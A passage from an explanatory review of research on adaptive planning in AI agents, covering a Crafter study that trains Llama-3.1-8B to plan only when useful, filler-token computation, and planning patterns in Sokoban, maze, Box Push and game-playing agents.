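The next step was to have the model decide for itself. Asking it to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. So the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages:

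1. The larger model played 1,024 games of Crafter, writing a plan every few steps. The smaller model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions.
2. The smaller model then played Crafter itself and improved by reinforcement learning. It could begin any answer with a plan or give only an action, and the researchers could subtract a penalty for the length of each plan.

For comparison, another copy of the model was trained on the same games with the plans removed. The copy that had seen the plans learned to imitate the actions better, and it stayed ahead during reinforcement learning.

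The first stage was essential. When the researchers skipped it and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model that was allowed to plan did worse than one that wasn't, because its plans weren't good enough to reward. Similarly, the pretrained agent in Hanna and Corrado's grid world learned to use its letters only because they already triggered useful behavior.

After both stages, the small model earned more reward in Crafter than the untrained large one, 0.387 against 0.379, and wrote 85% less text. The reduction in text is the more impressive result, because the difference in reward is tiny and only the small model had practiced the game.

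It is harder to tell how well the model chooses when to plan. In another language model's assessment, reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16% to 20%, and the share that it dropped for good reason from 35% to 41%. These changes are modest, and because they describe what happened to plans after the agent made them, they don't show whether it needed a plan at that point.

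A higher penalty on plans made the model write fewer of them without much loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to plan internally, but it may equally have learned good reactions that need no plan, like Labiosa and Hanna's agent. Researchers could tell which only by examining the inside of the network, and the same is true for an agent that stops walking in circles.

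### Filler tokens

A written plan records a language model's intermediate results and gives the model more computation before it answers. Filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, provide only the extra computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers on two artificial problems and found that a row of dots let the networks solve cases they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately. The networks learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training examples, so a model doesn't automatically benefit from producing filler.

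Like the thinking steps in Sokoban, the dots were inserted by the researchers and carry no information, but they help in a different way. Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed at the earlier positions, so more dots allow more calculations in parallel without lengthening the chain of calculations that leads to the answer. Waiting does lengthen the chain in the Sokoban network, because each tick starts from the result of the previous one. The network needs this longer chain to extend a route square by square.

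### Which patterns the Sokoban agent shares

The maze agent plans most at the start of a trial, and the Sokoban agent makes most of its cycles at the start of a level. Muppidi and colleagues found that their Pac-Man agent also becomes more reactive late in the game. In Tetris, however, planning increases as the game goes on, because the board is nearly empty at first and gets more difficult as it fills up. Planning agents plan when they have no good plan for their situation. In a maze or a Sokoban level this is usually at the beginning, but early planning is not a general mark of such agents.

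Most of these agents also plan more when the problem is harder, whether that means a longer route, a fuller board or an unfamiliar layout. The evidence from Sokoban is indirect. The agent's plans are worse when a cycle begins, and levels with longer solutions need more free thinking steps. But FAR.AI hasn't published how the number of cycles varies with difficulty, which would be the closest equivalent to how the maze agent's number of rollouts varies with distance.

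There is little evidence that agents plan more before irreversible choices. In most of these tasks, either the agent can correct a bad move or, as in the decision tree, the rules require all planning to happen before the first move. Snake and Box Push come closest to testing the idea, but the researchers did not separate irreversible choices from choices that were difficult for other reasons in either task. The Sokoban agent often cycles before it touches a box, which fits the idea, but it also pushes boxes too early on many of the levels that it fails without extra time.

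Labiosa and Hanna's Box Push agent would suit a proper test because its levels are small enough for a program to determine, for every position, whether any available push would make the level unsolvable. Researchers could then compare positions that are equally far from a solution and equally familiar to the reactive policy, and check whether the agent calls the planner more often when such a push is available. The same comparison would work for cycles in FAR.AI's agent.

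The maze agent and the Box Push agent both plan less as their reactions improve during training. Free thinking steps also become less useful to the Sokoban agent as it trains, but only on medium levels, not on hard ones.

Planning agents also tend to plan less when planning has a larger downside. The Box Push agent does this, and so do the Hex and Go agents when they have little time on their clocks. The Sokoban agents spent about the same total time on cycles and NOOPs when waiting had a lower penalty. But FAR.AI's researchers left the discount factor unchanged, and with the figures from the worked example, halving the penalty reduces the loss from a six-step pause by only about a quarter. An experiment that varied the discount factor as well would show whether the Sokoban agents' total stalling also falls as the loss from waiting grows.
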